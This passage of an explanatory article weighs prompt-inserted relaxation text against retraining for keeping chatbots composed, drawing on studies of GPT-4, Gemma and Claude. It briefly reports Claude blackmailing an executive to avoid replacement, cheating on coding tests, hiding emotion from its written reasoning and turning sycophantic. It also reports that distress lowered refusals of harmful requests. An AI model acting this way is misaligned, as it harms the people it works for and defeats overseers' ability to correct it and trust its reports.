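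Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually pay by the token. A 300-word exercise is roughly 400 tokens. In the experiment, GPT-4 answered 20 items for each of 25 pairings of story and exercise, so the exercises added only about 200,000 tokens.

A service would pay for the text again with every reply, because its software resends the whole conversation each time. One 400-token exercise at the start of a chat with 30 replies adds 12,000 tokens. If the service inserts a new exercise after every user message and keeps the old ones, the total is 186,000, because the conversation sent for the last reply includes 30 copies. Even with only one exercise per conversation, a million replies would add 400 million tokens.

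Fine-tuning costs more at the start but doesn't lengthen later prompts. Suppose a developer trains a model on 560 example conversations, the number used in a study of Google's Gemma described below. If each conversation has 2,000 tokens, and training on a token costs five times as much as reading it, the training costs as much as reading 5.6 million tokens. Adding the relaxation text, at 400 tokens per reply, would cost the same after 14,000 replies.

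The length and the factor of five are guesses. Staff time, testing and failed attempts could also make retraining a hundred times as expensive, in which case calming text would be cheaper for the first 1.4 million replies. That is plenty for a small service, but a large one might send that many quickly.

A better argument for inserted text is that almost anyone can use it. A company that rents a model through an API may be unable to change the weights, but it can change its prompts in an afternoon. It can also remove the text if it causes problems, or try it on a new model when the old one is withdrawn.

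### The missing test of behaviour

Low cost only matters if the text works. The argument that it would help users has four steps:

1. Trauma stories raise GPT-4's reported anxiety. The experiment shows this clearly.
2. Such stories also make the model's other answers worse, for example more biased. The group found this in GPT-3.5, but its evidence for GPT-4 was thin.
3. Relaxation texts lower the reported anxiety. The experiment shows this too.
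4. Relaxation texts also reduce the bias or otherwise improve the answers. The study never tested this.

A lower anxiety score doesn't necessarily mean less bias. In the group's own work on GPT-3.5, happy text lowered the anxiety score below its neutral level but slightly raised bias. A relaxation text could also lower the score while raising bias.

The team could have tested this with materials it already had, by giving GPT-4 the earlier study's ambiguous scenes after a trauma story alone, after a story and an exercise, and after a story and the vacuum-cleaner manual. If the exercise reduced stereotyped answers more than the manual did, the proposal would have some direct support. Clinicians could also rate the model's replies to distressed users without knowing which prompts contained an exercise.

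Ben-Zion and colleagues leave effects on other tasks, such as medical decisions, to future research. But they write that their findings suggest a viable way of "ensuring safer and more ethical human-AI interactions", a claim that goes well beyond a questionnaire score.

In press coverage, Rogelberg went further, reporting that ChatGPT "responded more objectively to users" after the breathing techniques and guided meditations. This is wrong because the experiment had no users and the researchers didn't measure objectivity.

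### Emotion and decisions in other models

Later studies have tested whether emotional text changes what models do, with mixed results. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. The player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw, but their large penalties make them lose money over time. The other two pay only $50 per draw but make money overall. A good player gradually learns to avoid the losing decks.

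Before the game, each model wrote a short scene meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, and the scene stayed in the conversation. The main tests used four fairly small open models, each set up as an agent in three ways, with 18 runs per configuration. On average, the induced emotion had no significant effect on the agents' decisions.

Anger did have some effects in particular set-ups. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was slower to recover from a bad start after an angry scene. In its simplest set-up, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier after an angry scene, while gpt-oss-20b settled later. These changes didn't consistently lead to worse choices.

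This result weakens the idea that any emotional text will disturb a model's judgement, but it doesn't rule out harm in a support chat. Eighteen runs could miss a small effect, and a gambling game has little in common with a conversation about an assault. Ho and colleagues also didn't test calming text.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, emotion had large effects on decisions. The researchers induced it either by prompting the model to simulate a feeling or by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a pattern for the emotion to the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude.

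One task offered a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $5 for sure or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so a player who cares only about average winnings should take it. Without any induced emotion, Qwen3-4B almost always chose the option with the higher average value. When the prompt called for fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When the prompt called for anger, it gambled more, even when the certain sum was worth more.

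Milder wording in the prompt didn't reliably reduce these effects. Changing the model's internal activity had more moderate effects, closer to those in people, and the model's choices still depended on the possible winnings when fear was induced this way. But this method was less reliable.

The two studies may disagree because they prompted the models differently. Ho and colleagues put a scene in the conversation and let the model play. Tak and colleagues told the model to act as if it had the emotion, and one of their illustrations shows a model reasoning that it should avoid gambles because the user wants it to show fear. Ben-Zion's prompts resembled both, with a story and apparently an instruction to imagine being a human with emotions, so it is hard to say which result better predicts how GPT-4 would have behaved.

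In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that Ben-Zion's distressing texts made models somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that the relaxation texts, given alone, did no better than neutral ones.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the best reason to think calm could matter. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero, and weakening it by the same amount raised the rate to 66%.

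The team also gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. Claude cheated about 65% of the time when the team strongly suppressed "calm" and about 10% of the time when they strongly boosted it.

These effects are much larger than any shown for relaxation text, but the researchers produced them by changing the model's internal activity directly. An exercise about a beach might strengthen the same pattern while the model reads it, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors change with the text, so the effect might fade when the model returns to the user's story.

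A service also can't reliably judge its calming text by how composed the replies sound alone. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, Claude cheated more often, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its written reasoning.

### Retraining Gemma

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tried both calming text and retraining on the same model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. The problem it addressed was different from Ben-Zion's. When users kept telling Gemma its answers were wrong, its replies tended to sound distressed, sometimes ending in capital letters and rows of sad faces.

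To measure this, they gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected each answer, over three to eight turns. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the distress in each response from 0 to 10. On a sample of 260 responses, a second judge, GPT-5-mini, scored 78% within one point of Claude's rating. Unlike a questionnaire, this scale measures what a user would see, though it doesn't measure the quality of the answer.

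In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of Gemma's runs scored 5 or more, which counts as high frustration. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

The researchers first tried reassuring Gemma by telling it at the start that it was naturally calm and didn't take criticism personally, and by adding an encouraging line to each later message. In three-turn puzzle conversations, this lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of responses still showed high frustration, a higher share than any model outside the two Google families produced without reassurance.

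They then used the reassured model to make training data. They kept only its calmest responses, removed the reassuring text from the prompts, and paired 280 of these responses with frustrated responses to the same questions. They needed only one pass through the data to train Gemma on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the other.

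Across all the evaluations, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. The examples were all number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to other questions, longer conversations and rude users. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall.

The 10.5% and 0.3% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from one kind of conversation and the second from all of them. But retraining clearly worked better here, and it needed far less data than Ben-Zion and colleagues' description of fine-tuning suggests. Calming text was still useful for producing the retraining examples, though it was no longer needed afterwards.

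Retraining can also fail. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm responses, without the frustrated ones for comparison, didn't reduce Gemma's distress, and one version made it slightly worse. Even the retraining that worked mainly prevented distress and didn't reliably end it. When the researchers had the retrained model continue responses that were already extremely frustrated, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more.

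Training also risks only teaching a model to hide its reactions. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in Gemma and found that its internal emotional signals had fallen too, but they warn that more capable models may behave differently. Anthropic's team shares this worry and argues that it is safer for models to express such reactions visibly than to learn to conceal them.

How much work retraining takes depends on the problem. Reducing Gemma's outbursts took 280 pairs of examples that the model wrote itself. Making a chatbot less biased after a user describes a trauma could be harder, because someone would first have to decide what a good reply looks like, and clinicians' time is expensive. Some services could avoid the problem by choosing a steadier model, since most of those tested showed little of this distress.

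### Consent and long conversations

Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that inserting text for a user's benefit raises questions of transparency and consent, but they don't say how a service should handle these questions. Text that a service adds in response to a user's disclosure is more personal than a standing system instruction, because the service has to decide that the user sounds distressed and then change the conversation without telling them.

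In the New York Times article republished by The Star, James Dobson, a cultural scholar who advises Dartmouth College on AI, said that users should be fully informed about how these chatbots were trained. It would be reasonable to tell them about inserted text as well. Telling them shouldn't make the exercise less effective, since the text acts on the model, not the user. Inserted text is also easier to inspect than retraining, because an auditor can read it.

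Calming text is harder to use in long conversations. Gemma's average frustration rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a test with a single message would have missed most of it. Ben-Zion's experiment had only single messages. A real service would have to decide when to insert an exercise and whether to repeat it. It would also have to handle cases where the model mistakes the exercise for something the user wrote, which could lead it to reply about ocean breezes to someone who has just described an attack.

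Another approach is to monitor the conversation instead of trying to calm the model. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a system that prompts a language model to look for harmful emotional patterns in a chat and intervene when it finds one. Like calming text, SHIELD doesn't require retraining, but it focuses on what is happening to the user.

### Whether a calmer model listens better

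A good therapist stays calm while a patient describes something terrible, and Ben-Zion and colleagues hope chatbots can learn to do the same. But therapists sometimes have to disagree with patients, and being calm may make this harder for a chatbot.

When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "calm" vector in Claude, the model became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Strengthening the "happy" or "loving" vector had the same effect. Weakening any of the three made Claude less sycophantic but harsher.

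One test prompt came from a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint. Claude normally disagreed politely, explained how coincidences can mislead people, and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With "calm" strongly suppressed, it swore at the user, said they were having a mental breakdown, and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. With "loving" strongly boosted, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the delusion.

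A lower anxiety score could mean that a model has become steadier or just more agreeable. A model that is too agreeable would be unsafe in a mental-health service, so any test of calming text should check whether the model still challenges false and dangerous beliefs.

### The metaphor and the vulnerable user

The writer Nicholas Carr, a longstanding critic of digital technology, objects to talk of chatbot anxiety. He told the New York Times that "even a metaphorical blurring" of the line between human emotions and computer outputs seemed "ethically questionable". He also thought it perverse that lonely people, who already socialise through screens, tell themselves that talking with computers can relieve their unhappiness.

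The coverage gives him some support. Ben-Zion and colleagues say that "state anxiety" is a metaphor, but Rogelberg wrote that ChatGPT can experience "anxiety" that shows up as moodiness towards users. Someone who believes this may trust a chatbot more than they should, or feel guilty about upsetting it.

Anthropic's researchers defend some use of emotional language because a word such as "desperate" can refer to a measurable pattern inside the model that changes its behaviour. This defence doesn't extend to Ben-Zion's study, which didn't measure any such pattern.

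Ben-Zion told Marketplace that he was worried about someone in a vulnerable position who tells a chatbot about a trauma and gets bad or even harmful advice, not about ChatGPT's "so-called anxiety". Many people may be in that position. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* on a study in which almost half of the generative-AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help.

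Ben-Zion compared chatbots to medicines, which must go through clinical trials that look for side effects, and said nothing similar was happening with AI. In July 2025 he argued for protecting users in a one-page comment in Nature, *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*. In the abstract, he warns that chatbots which simulate conversations with famous actors or science-fiction characters can have real-world consequences. Mandatory safeguards would apply even to companies that have no interest in keeping their chatbots calm.
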